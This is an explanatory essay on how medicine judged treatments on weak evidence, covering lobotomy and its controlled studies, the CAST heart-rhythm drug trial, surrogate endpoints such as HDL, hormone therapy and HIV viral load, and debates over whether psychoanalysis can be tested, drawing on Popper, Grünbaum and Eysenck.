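Moniz received half of the 1949 prize in medicine "for his discovery of the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses", as the Nobel Prize's page *Egas Moniz* records. This citation credits him with finding a treatment that worked and does not mention his theory. But in 1949, almost all the evidence that leucotomy worked came from reports without a comparison group.

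Jansson, a Swedish psychiatrist who later belonged to the assembly that awards the prize, defends the decision. He argues that doctors then had no other effective treatment for schizophrenia, and that lobotomy at least made life more bearable for patients and the people around them. Having no alternative is a good reason to try an operation on desperate patients, but it is not evidence that the operation has therapeutic value.

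Moniz had also invented cerebral angiography, a way of making the brain's blood vessels visible on X-rays, and modern techniques build on it. *The mystery of angiography and the "unawarded" Nobel Prize* reports that colleagues nominated him twice for this work and the committee's expert, Hans Christian Jacobaeus, recommended against him both times. Moniz instead received the prize for lobotomy, the weaker of his two achievements.

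*Godfather of the Lobotomy* credits Moniz's Nobel Prize with helping to bring lobotomy into the medical mainstream. Doctors who took the prize as confirmation were counting the same evidence twice, because it rested on favourable reports they could already read. The prize was also partly a result of the operation's popularity. Freeman organised an international congress on psychosurgery in Lisbon in 1948, where Moniz presided and efforts to nominate him were under way.

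### Comparisons with patients who had no operation

The Columbia-Greystone project of 1947 was an early attempt at a controlled comparison. Its researchers studied 48 patients, operating on 24 and using the other 24 as controls, and published detailed results in 1949. The surgeons used several different operations, many of which removed areas of the brain's surface instead of cutting the fibres beneath. Six of the controls later had lobotomies themselves. The project was too small and its operations too varied to settle whether lobotomy worked.

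Larger studies followed. According to Cooper, Friedman and colleagues (1951) and Barahal (1958) used as controls patients doctors had selected for lobotomy but did not operate on because nobody gave consent. Robin's *A Controlled Study of the Effects of Leucotomy* (1958) and McKenzie and Kaczanowski's *Prefrontal Leukotomy* (1964) compared lobotomy patients with similar patients who had not had the operation.

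| Study | Operated | Controls | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, 1951 | 254 | 100 | 2 years | 38% of operated patients lived at home, against 2% of controls |
| Barahal, 1958 | 1,000 | Number not given by Cooper | 5–10 years | At least 16% of operated patients left hospital, against 2% of controls |
| Robin, 1958 | 198 | 198 | 10 years | Surgery did not improve the chance of discharge |
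| McKenzie and Kaczanowski, 1964 | 183 | A closely similar group | 5 years | No significant difference in discharge |

The two favourable studies share a weakness. McKenzie and Kaczanowski suspected that families who agreed to surgery had different attitudes from those who refused, and that this affected the patients' chances. Cooper finds this explanation unsatisfying because agreeing to brain surgery now hardly seems a sign of a supportive family. But a family that wanted the operation may have hoped to bring the patient home, and discharge depended partly on having a home to go to.

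Robin's study is limited in a different way, because most of his patients had been in hospital for less than two years, a period when many people recover anyway. His results are therefore weak evidence about the chronic cases for which lobotomy seemed most justified. McKenzie and Kaczanowski's results are more relevant to those cases, because most of their patients had been ill for many years. None of the four studies assigned patients at random, so together they cast doubt on the operation's value but do not prove that it never helped.

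The unfavourable results came too late to protect most patients. McKenzie and Kaczanowski published fifteen years after Moniz's prize and about a decade after lobotomies were most common. Robin followed his patients for ten years, so they must have had their surgery by 1948, and a two-year comparison of the same people could have appeared by 1950.

### Valenstein's and Pressman's accounts

Valenstein blames ambitious doctors, uncritical colleagues and journalists, rivalry between specialties, and hospitals that wanted to save money. He stresses that lobotomy was mainstream medicine and that desperate families often welcomed it. In his view the main failure was that the operation spread before anyone had tested it adequately.

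The historian Jack Pressman, in *Last Resort* (1998), argues that whether a treatment works depends on the needs of its time. In 1949 doctors mostly reserved lobotomy for patients whom other treatments had failed, and neither they nor the patients' families distinguished sharply between a patient feeling better and being easier to manage. By those standards, he argues, lobotomy worked in 1949, though it would not now. Porter, in *Cruel adjustments*, complains that Pressman avoids psychiatric power and surgical abuse, but accepts that the operation was sensible by the psychiatric standards of its day.

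Cooper supports part of Pressman's case with a calculation. She gives a natural recovery a value of 100, a recovery after lobotomy 60, and both death and remaining in hospital 0. With the figures available around 1950, a long-term patient could expect:

- with a lobotomy, 0.33 × 60 = 20
- without one, 0.05 × 100 = 5

The case for the operation depends on the 33%, which came from studies without good controls. With that figure, the operation looks clearly worthwhile, and it still would if Cooper valued a recovery after lobotomy at only 20. If surgery instead leaves the chance of discharge at 5%, as McKenzie and Kaczanowski's results suggest, its expected value falls to 3 and the patient is better off refusing.

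Pressman's account is a persuasive defense of an individual doctor in 1949 who had read the literature and had a patient with no other prospects. It does not excuse the operations on people who were much less ill. Astral Codex Ten describes a twelve-year-old boy who had a lobotomy essentially because his stepmother disliked him.

The profession as a whole had less excuse than the individual doctor. Psychiatrists in New York had compared operated and unoperated patients as early as 1922 to test Cotton's claims. Moniz had spent about three years on angiography, working on animals and corpses before he obtained a useful image from a living patient, but he did no preliminary experiments for leucotomy. Valenstein is therefore right that doctors neglected a test within their reach, although ambition explains this only in part. He himself thinks that someone else would have introduced the operation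 if Moniz had not, because demand was great.

### Chlorpromazine and the end of lobotomy

In 1952 the French psychiatrists Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker introduced chlorpromazine, the first drug with a definite effect on schizophrenia. American doctors could prescribe it from 1954, and the number of lobotomies in the United States fell steadily from then on. The unfavourable controlled studies appeared in 1958 and 1964, so they cannot have started the decline.

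Doubts about lobotomy predated chlorpromazine. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, a comparison of 175 patients, reported that failures and relapses were common, and the Soviet Union banned psychosurgery. Such doubts may have made doctors readier to switch to the drug, but they had not stopped the practice in the United States or Britain. Chlorpromazine was a cheaper way to calm disturbed patients and did not require surgery or destroy brain tissue. Sceptical editorials in medical journals cited McKenzie and Kaczanowski in 1964 and 1965, by which time interest in lobotomy had dwindled.

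The arrival of a rival treatment did not show how well lobotomy had worked, and reviews as late as 1982 were still inconclusive. A few surgeons kept performing much smaller, more precise operations, mainly for severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. In 1998, surgeons in Sweden were performing about five a year.

The arrival of chlorpromazine also revealed a harm that Cooper's calculation omits. Lobotomy is irreversible, so patients who had it were less able to benefit from treatments discovered later. One of the first articles on the drug describes a woman who improved greatly on it after her family had refused the lobotomy her doctors proposed.

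## Heart-rhythm drugs and other treatments judged by surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Psychiatrists who judged lobotomy by counting discharges used a crude surrogate for recovery. Heart specialists in the 1980s had a much more precise one, because portable recorders let them count a patient's abnormal heartbeats over a whole day. Drugs that reduced this count became popular in the United States. When researchers finally compared two of them with a placebo in people who had survived a heart attack, the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

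### From extra heartbeats to sudden death

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle. Survivors often have extra, early beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. According to the registry record for the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the following year. About half of these deaths were sudden, and doctors presumed that the usual cause was a fatal rhythm disturbance.

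The case for the drugs went as follows:

1. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. Extra beats can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the ventricles quiver and stop pumping blood.
3. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats.
4. The drugs should therefore prevent sudden deaths.

Doctors had good evidence for the first and third steps. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), report that ventricular rhythm disturbances are associated with an almost fourfold risk of death from heart complications. The second step was plausible but uncertain, because a badly scarred heart might cause both the extra beats and the fibrillation, in which case suppressing the beats would not remove the danger. The conclusion also depended on the assumption that the drugs had no other effect on the heart that could kill.

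The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved encainide and flecainide for patients with life-threatening or severely troublesome rhythms, but doctors also gave them to people with milder disturbances. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial published soon after the trial stopped, cites the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs. Maloney adds that advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk that the drugs would themselves disturb the rhythm. In a survey done before the trial's results were known, about half of the 252 cardiologists who replied said they gave some rhythm drug to patients like those in the trial, though beta-blockers, an older class, were the most common first choice.

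Earlier trials had given reasons for doubt. Beta-blockers were the only rhythm drugs that had reduced deaths after a heart attack, and they affect the heart in many ways besides controlling its rhythm. Trials of the other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small, and many had enrolled patients without checking that they had frequent extra beats.

One small trial had pointed to harm. In 1980, British researchers gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a drug called lorcainide and gave 47 a placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* recounts that by the sixth week, only 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But nine of the lorcainide patients had died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers called lorcainide an effective rhythm drug and noted that they had not designed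 the study to measure survival. They attributed the deaths to chance and did not publish the trial until 1993.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute first ran a pilot study of 500 patients from 1982 to 1986. The study confirmed that the drugs suppressed the beats and that patients would keep taking them, but it was too small to show any effect on deaths. The full trial began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987, with a target of 4,400.

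Eligible patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra ventricular beats an hour, which caused mild symptoms or none. The average age was 61, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010).

Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find one that suppressed the beats. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes 2,309 patients who entered this phase, of whom 1,727 (75%) responded. For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned only these responders to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which.

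This selection gave the theory its best chance. Everyone in the comparison had extra beats that a drug could suppress, so if the drugs failed to save lives, poor rhythm control could not be the explanation. The selection also removed patients who had reacted badly in the first few days.

In April 1989 an independent board reviewed the results so far and was surprised to find that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, gives the final totals after an average of ten months, and the causes of death were as follows:

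| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance of rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rates were:

- on a drug, 63 / 755 = 8.3%
- on placebo, 26 / 743 = 3.5%

The difference of 4.8 percentage points means one additional death for about every 21 people treated. Most of the additional deaths came from heart-rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. If all 200,000 users had resembled the trial's patients, the drugs would have caused nearly 10,000 deaths in ten months. But many took them for other conditions, so nobody knows the real number.

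Doctors were unlikely to notice this harm in their own practices. A doctor with twenty such patients would typically have lost one or two in ten months on the drugs, and one or none without them. A death rate of 8.3% would not have looked alarming, since doctors expected 8 to 15% of survivors to die in the first year. The placebo group's death rate was much lower, probably because the trial had selected healthier patients. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that the drug companies had data on more than 3,000 patients and had seen no sign of the problem.

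The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, in patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the researchers also stopped this part early, because too many patients died in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit had become very unlikely. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

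Doctors learned the news from the newspapers, and Maloney describes their anger at getting calls from frightened patients when they knew no more than the patients did. But within days the FDA and the manufacturers told doctors to stop using the two drugs for milder rhythm disturbances. A single large trial that measured deaths had overturned a belief about treatment that had survived a decade of weaker evidence.

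Some cardiologists now think the profession drew too broad a lesson from the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the warning against flecainide after a heart attack but objects that doctors extended it to other heart conditions that the trial never studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* agrees and adds that few of the trial's patients had undergone the procedures now used to restore blood flow to the heart. Both papers are right about what the trial covered, but establishing that flecainide is safe in those other patients would require a separate trial.

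### How a drug can improve the measurement and harm the patient

Fleming and DeMets explain such failures with causal diagrams. In the ideal case, the disease affects the outcome only through the surrogate, and the drug acts only on the surrogate. Any change the drug makes to the surrogate then also affects the patient's outcome.

A drug can improve a surrogate without improving the outcome for several reasons. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease that does not lead to the outcome. The disease may cause the outcome by several routes, only one of which the drug blocks. Fleming and DeMets think the most likely explanation in general is that the drug also affects the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. If so, encainide and flecainide would prevent deaths by reducing extra beats but cause deaths through some other change in the heart.

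Nobody has established what that other change was. The drugs slow electrical signals through the heart muscle, and this may make fibrillation more likely in muscle that is short of blood. A later analysis of the trial's data supports this idea. Events that looked like new episodes of poor blood supply were about equally common in both groups, but 55 were fatal in the treated group and 17 in the placebo group. The drugs may have made some heart attacks fatal that patients would otherwise have survived.

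Because of these two paths, the trial was a decisive test of whether the drugs save lives, but not of whether extra beats cause sudden death. Suppressing the beats could have prevented a third of deaths, reducing the rate from 3.5% to 2.3%, while the drugs killed another 6% of patients by the second path. The total would still have been the observed 8.3%.

A correct account of how a treatment works can still give a wrong prediction, because laboratory work can confirm each step towards the intended benefit without revealing an effect that nobody has thought to look for. Sodium fluoride, for example, does stimulate bone growth, and doctors prescribed it to women with osteoporosis although the FDA had not approved it for this use. In a four-year trial of 202 women, fluoride increased bone density in the lower spine by 35%, but the women taking it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared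 with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that the new bone was brittle.

A treatment can also improve a surrogate while its benefits and harms cancel out. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, as the theory predicted, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%.

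### Prentice's conditions

In the same year that the trial stopped the two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Two conditions go most of the way to securing this. He wrote them in terms of death rates over time, but course slides from the University of Washington give a simpler form, where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome:

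1. P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)
2. P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S) is the probability of the outcome for patients with a given value of the surrogate. The first condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, so once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing the treatment as well doesn't help us predict the outcome. The second is that the surrogate carries some information about the outcome.

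The first condition matters most. If it holds, the death rate on each treatment is the average of P(T | S), weighted by how common each value of S is among the patients who receive that treatment. A treatment that doesn't change S therefore doesn't change T.

Extra heartbeats met the second condition, because they predict death, but failed the first, because they did not capture the drugs' whole effect. If they had, patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed would have died at the same rate as placebo patients who had equally few. Since patients with fewer extra beats are less likely to die, that rate should have been below the placebo group's average of 3.5%, but the death rate among patients on the drugs was 8.3%.

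Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing two drugs that lower it, but hardly for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, with good reason. Researchers can check the first condition directly only by running a trial that records both the surrogate and the true outcome, and by then they know whether that treatment works. The surrogate saves time only if they can assume that later treatments resemble the one already tested.

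*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) discusses cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average, a better surrogate improves the outcome on average, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. For example, a drug might remove many extra heartbeats in most patients, for whom they are nearly harmless, but add a few in a minority for whom each one is dangerous. Deaths would then rise even though the average number of extra beats fell.

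### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. MDedge, a medical news service, quotes the Chicago cardiologist Michael Davidson as saying that the 50% rise in HDL in earlier studies was so large that it should have reduced deaths significantly. He also thought the benefit would outweigh a known side effect, higher blood pressure.

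Barter, Caulfield and Eriksson (2007), in *Effects of torcetrapib in patients at high risk for coronary events*, report a trial of 15,067 patients. All took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, by 25%. Both changes should have helped, but 93 patients taking torcetrapib died, compared with 59 of the others. The researchers had planned to follow patients for four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days (NEJM Clinician).

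Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gives two possible explanations: torcetrapib might have a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, or blocking CETP might produce HDL that does not work properly. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality, although higher blood pressure had been the obvious candidate for the cause of harm. Torcetrapib also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt.

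Evacetrapib, a later drug of the same type, more than doubled HDL in a trial of about 12,000 patients published in 2017. It caused no increase in deaths, so torcetrapib's harm probably came from something peculiar to that drug. But evacetrapib did not prevent heart attacks either. The theory had apparently been wrong about both torcetrapib's other effects and the benefit of raising HDL in this way.

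### Hormone therapy after menopause

Doctors who prescribed oestrogen after menopause to protect the heart had better evidence than a surrogate endpoint. Hormones improved cholesterol levels, but researchers had also counted heart attacks and found 35 to 50% less heart disease among women who took hormones than among those who did not.

A trial published in 1998 assigned 2,763 women with heart disease to oestrogen and progestin or to placebo. The hormones lowered LDL cholesterol by 11% and raised HDL cholesterol by 10% relative to placebo, but 172 women taking them had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on placebo. Four years later, researchers reported on 16,608 generally healthy women in the Women's Health Initiative. Each year, about 37 in every 10,000 women on the combined hormones had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 30 on placebo.

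The observational studies measured the right outcome but compared groups that were not alike. Women who chose hormones tended to be richer, slimmer and more likely to see a doctor regularly, all of which are associated with less heart disease. Age may also explain part of the disagreement. Women in the Women's Health Initiative were 63 on average, whereas most users in the earlier studies had started near menopause, and the results were closer in later analyses that adjusted for this difference. The observational studies may therefore have been less wrong about younger women, but they were a poor basis for prescribing hormones to prevent heart disease.

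### Where surrogates have worked

Trials that count deaths need many patients and many years. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming acknowledge in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that the resources such trials require are a powerful incentive to look for something quicker. One trial of a drug to prevent prostate cancer would have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths, and using biopsies instead cut that number to about a third. When a trial of an effective drug takes years, patients who could have benefited die before the results arrive.

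Blood pressure has the best record as a surrogate endpoint, predicting most but not all of the effects of the drugs that lower it. In an early American trial, a treatment programme that began with diuretics reduced total deaths by 17% among people with mildly raised pressure. A 2021 analysis of 48 trials found that lowering systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, by 5 millimetres of mercury prevented about a tenth of major cardiovascular events. Fleming and DeMets warned in 1996 that calcium channel blockers, a newer class of drugs, might lower blood pressure and still do harm. A later trial of 33,357 patients found that one of them, amlodipine, prevented heart attacks and deaths as well as a diuretic did, but patients taking it developed heart failure more often. The researchers stopped testing another drug in the same trial, doxazosin, early because patients taking it developed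 heart failure about twice as often as those on the diuretic.

Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, became a successful surrogate endpoint for HIV drugs, which careful critics did not foresee. Early trials used the CD4 count, the number of a type of immune cell that the virus destroys. Fleming and DeMets reviewed 16 trials and found that the count improved significantly in seven of the eight where treatment delayed AIDS or death, and in six of the eight where it did not. They were cautious about viral load because the new protease inhibitors reduced it only briefly, but combinations of drugs kept it low. In a trial of 1,156 patients published in 1997, 6% of those who took a protease inhibitor with two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those who took only the older drugs. American deaths from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997, and the FDA came to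 approve HIV drugs based on viral load. The virus causes the disease, so viral load comes close to the single chain of arrows in the ideal diagram.

A surrogate can also lead doctors to reject a treatment that works. Children with chronic granulomatous disease have immune cells that swallow bacteria but cannot kill them. Researchers expected the drug interferon gamma to restore the cells' ability to kill bacteria, and first planned a short trial that would measure only this. They extended the trial before it began and found that the drug reduced serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the cells' ability to kill bacteria, so the shorter trial would have missed the benefit.

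### Drugs approved on surrogates

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them. The other 26 were not necessarily useless, because the evidence for some of them was still incomplete.

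It can take years to learn whether a drug approved on a surrogate endpoint helps patients. Golodirsen and casimersen are drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which boys lack the muscle protein dystrophin. The FDA approved them in 2019 and 2021 because they slightly increased the amount of dystrophin in muscle. In November 2025 their manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, announced the results of the confirmatory trial, which mainly measured how well boys climbed four steps. Boys taking the drugs had not done significantly better than boys on placebo, though the result does not rule out a small benefit. By then, doctors had been able to prescribe golodirsen for almost six years.

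## Psychoanalysis and theories that fit any evidence

Sigmund Freud, a Viennese neurologist, developed psychoanalysis from the 1890s as both a theory of the mind and a method of treatment. He taught that unconscious wishes and memories cause neuroses, a broad class of disorders that included phobias and obsessions. In treatment, the patient says whatever comes to mind, a technique called free association, and the analyst interprets it. Psychoanalysis dominated American psychiatry in the decades after the Second World War. Unlike the two heart-rhythm drugs, which a single large trial discredited, psychoanalysis never had a test that its practitioners agreed would settle whether Freud was right. His critics disagreed about whether such a test was possible.

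### Repression, resistance and reaction formation

Freud called repression the "corner-stone" of psychoanalysis. In his theory, the mind keeps forbidden wishes, mostly sexual or aggressive, out of consciousness, but they return in disguise as neurotic symptoms, dreams and slips of the tongue. In *A century of psychoanalysis*, the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum notes that analysts took this unified explanation as a sign that the theory was valid. The phlogiston theory had given chemists a similarly unified explanation.

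Resistance is the patient's unconscious opposition to uncovering a repressed wish. It can appear as silence, lateness or disagreement with the analyst. Reaction formation replaces a feeling with its opposite, so that hostility appears as exaggerated kindness. Freud used this idea to explain delusions of persecution. In his account, a man who cannot admit to himself that he loves another man comes to hate him instead, then attributes the hatred to the other man and feels persecuted.

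These concepts may describe real behaviour. Heavy drinkers often deny that they drink too much, and people can be very polite to someone they dislike. But Freud gave no clear rule for predicting whether a feeling would appear openly or as its opposite. An analyst who believed that sons resent their fathers could therefore find support in both a hostile son and an unusually devoted one.

Freud (1937), in *Constructions in Analysis*, reports that a well-known scientist had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose", because they took agreement as confirmation and disagreement as resistance. Freud thought this unfair. He replied that analysts gave little weight to either answer and instead looked for indirect signs, such as new memories that fitted the interpretation. This was a better procedure, but the analyst still decided what fitted the interpretation.

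Freud held that every dream fulfils a wish, and he interpreted even an apparent counterexample as support. In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), he describes a patient who dreamt of going on holiday with her mother-in-law, something she had taken trouble to avoid. Freud concluded that she had wished to prove his theory wrong, and that the dream had fulfilled this wish.

### Popper's two men

In 1919 Karl Popper, later a leading philosopher of science, was a student in Vienna doing social work with Alfred Adler, a former colleague of Freud's who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler explained it easily without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler presumably now counted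 this case as part of that experience too.

Popper illustrates the problem with one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had achieved sublimation, redirecting his impulses towards something admirable. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Popper could think of no behaviour that either theory would fail to explain.

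Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars seen near the Sun should appear slightly out of place. Astronomers measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, and finding none would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it, a criterion called falsifiability. He thought case histories could not confirm what Freud and Adler said, but he did not conclude that Freud was wrong. He thought much of what the two said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology.

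### The complaint in terms of probability

How strongly an observation supports a theory depends on how likely the theory makes it, compared with a rival. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds on the theory are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

P(observation | theory) / P(observation | rival)

Suppose that, according to one theory, men's behaviour towards their bosses comes from an unconscious conflict with harsh fathers, and a rival theory denies this. Someone considers the two theories equally likely, then observes men with harsh fathers, each of whom is either defiant or submissive at work. The rival theory implies that defiance and submission are equally common.

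A supporter of a flexible version of the first theory explains defiance as the conflict coming out and submission as reaction formation, and has no reason to expect one more than the other. The ratio is then 0.5/0.5 = 1 for both, so neither changes the odds. A committed version holds that 80% of such men will be defiant. Each defiant man then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each submissive man by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After ten men, the probability of each version against the rival is:

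| Result | Flexible version | Committed version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 defiant, 2 submissive | 50% | 87% |
| 5 defiant, 5 submissive | 50% | 10% |

The committed version can gain support from cases because it can also lose support, whereas the flexible version would remain at 50% after a thousand cases. Supporters may not notice, because after hearing about a case they can make either behaviour seem to be what the theory implied. But no theory can make both behaviours very likely in advance, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

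This calculation also qualifies Popper's argument, because a theory can accommodate opposite results and still be testable if it makes one of them more likely than its rivals do. The committed version, for example, allows for some submissive men. Freud rarely stated such proportions, so nobody can calculate the ratio for most of his case histories. Popper's example of the two men shows more clearly that such cases could not help anyone choose between Freud and Adler.

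### Grünbaum's reply to Popper

Grünbaum (1986) argues in *Précis of The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* that Popper misjudged what was wrong with the evidence for psychoanalysis. He maintains that many of Freud's claims are testable and that some have failed.

Grünbaum's main example is Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality is a necessary cause of paranoid delusions. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Grünbaum points out that some openly homosexual people are paranoid, although they are not repressing the desire. Some paranoid people also feel persecuted only by the opposite sex, whereas Freud's explanation requires a persecutor of the same sex. Grünbaum had also suggested testing the claim on whole populations. If Freud was right, paranoia should become rarer as societies become more tolerant of homosexuality, because fewer people should repress it.

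Freud's account of forgetting has a similar problem. He wrote that the tendency to forget disagreeable things seemed universal, yet he admitted that distressing memories can be particularly hard to forget. Grünbaum concludes that something other than painfulness must determine which memories people lose, and that Freud never dealt with this adequately.

Grünbaum's examples show that some evidence could count against Freud. But Popper also asked whether analysts had ever agreed beforehand on what would refute psychoanalysis as a whole, and the examples do not show that they had. An analyst could give up the claim about paranoia and keep the rest of the theory. Physicists also rescued theories with auxiliary assumptions, but FitzGerald's contraction of moving bodies at least had a definite size.

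### The tally argument and suggestion

Freud knew that patients might accept an interpretation, or even feel better, simply because the analyst expected them to. He answered this objection in the last of his *Introductory Lectures on Psycho-Analysis*, arguing that an interpretation cures the patient only if it tallies with something real in the patient's mind. Grünbaum called this the "tally argument" and attributed two premises to it:

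1. Only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of their neuroses.
2. Patients need this insight to recover.

If both premises are true, a cure shows that the analyst's interpretations were correct. Grünbaum admired Freud for seeing the problem and taking a risk to solve it. The second premise is false if neurotic patients recover without analysis, and many do. *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?* is less admiring. It argues that the same reasoning would make modern evangelists sophisticated methodologists, and that the argument was less central for Freud than Grünbaum thinks.

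Without the tally argument, the problem of suggestion remains. Grünbaum argues that what patients say in analysis tends to reflect the analyst's expectations. An analyst who shows interest whenever a patient mentions childhood will probably hear more about childhood. In 1962 the American psychoanalyst Judd Marmor observed that patients of each school seemed to produce the material that confirmed their analyst's theories. Popper quotes a passage in which Freud conceded that most of the dreams useful in an analysis might come from the analyst's suggestion, but denied that this made the results less reliable.

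Grünbaum also argues that, even if patients were immune to suggestion, a patient's thoughts leading from a fear of horses to a memory of his father would not show that the memory caused the fear. He therefore thinks that sound evidence for Freud's main claims must come largely from studies outside the consulting room.

### Freud's retreat from the seduction theory

In 1896 Freud argued that hysteria, an illness with symptoms such as paralysis for which doctors could find no physical cause, always originated in sexual abuse in early childhood. He said his analyses had confirmed this in every case. In September 1897 he wrote to his friend Wilhelm Fliess that he no longer believed it. He had not completed any analysis satisfactorily, and the theory implied that fathers abused their children on a scale he found incredible. He later decided that many of the supposed memories were fantasies arising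 from the child's own wishes.

Grünbaum cites this as evidence that Freud could give up a theory when the facts went against it. It is good evidence against the claim that Freud never revised his views, although he took years to retract the theory publicly. His motives are also disputed. Jeffrey Masson, a former director of the Freud Archives, argued in *The Assault on Truth* (1984) that the abuse had been real and that Freud had lost his nerve.

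The episode counts against Freud's method more than his character. If the seduction theory was false, every case he analysed had appeared to confirm a false theory. If Masson is right, Freud later used much the same method to support a false theory about fantasies. Either way, repeated apparent confirmations in analysis were poor evidence.

### Psychoanalysis in American psychiatry and Eysenck's comparison

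Many analysts fled Nazi Europe for the United States, and after the war analysts led many university psychiatry departments. Wampold (2013), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, writes that psychotherapy at mid-century was mainly psychoanalysis, usually practised by physicians. The first edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-I (1952), drew largely on psychodynamic theory, the broader tradition that grew out of Freud's work.

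In *The Effects of Psychotherapy*, the London psychologist Hans Eysenck (1952) compared results from nineteen studies of more than 7,000 neurotic patients with two estimates of recovery without psychotherapy. One came from state hospitals that provided little more than custody. The other came from 500 people who had claimed disability insurance for a neurosis and whose family doctors had given them sedatives and reassurance.

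| Treatment | Recovered or improved |
|---|---|
| Psychoanalysis | 44% |
| Eclectic psychotherapy | 64% |
| Custody or a family doctor | 72% |

Eysenck remarked that more psychotherapy seemed to be associated with less recovery. But he formally concluded only that the figures did not prove that psychotherapy helped, and that settling the matter would require properly planned experiments.

The low figure for psychoanalysis depended on counting patients who stopped treatment as failures. About a third stopped, and among those who finished, the rate was 44/67, or about 66%. The groups also differed in ways nobody could correct for. The insured patients were mostly clerical workers, executives and professionals, and Eysenck admitted that the hospitals probably had more lenient standards for recovery than the therapists.

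Other critics questioned Eysenck's reading of the studies. Marks's *Hans Eysenck's False Claims Began in the 1950s and 60s* reproduces the summary of a 1962 paper in which Dührssen and Jorswieck re-examined four of the original psychoanalytic reports. They found 80% positive results where Eysenck gave 43%, and could not reproduce his percentages even by his own method. Hans Strupp, an American psychotherapy researcher, objected in 1963 that Eysenck treated neurosis like a physical illness that people catch and get over, and that "outcome" had no clear meaning in the studies.

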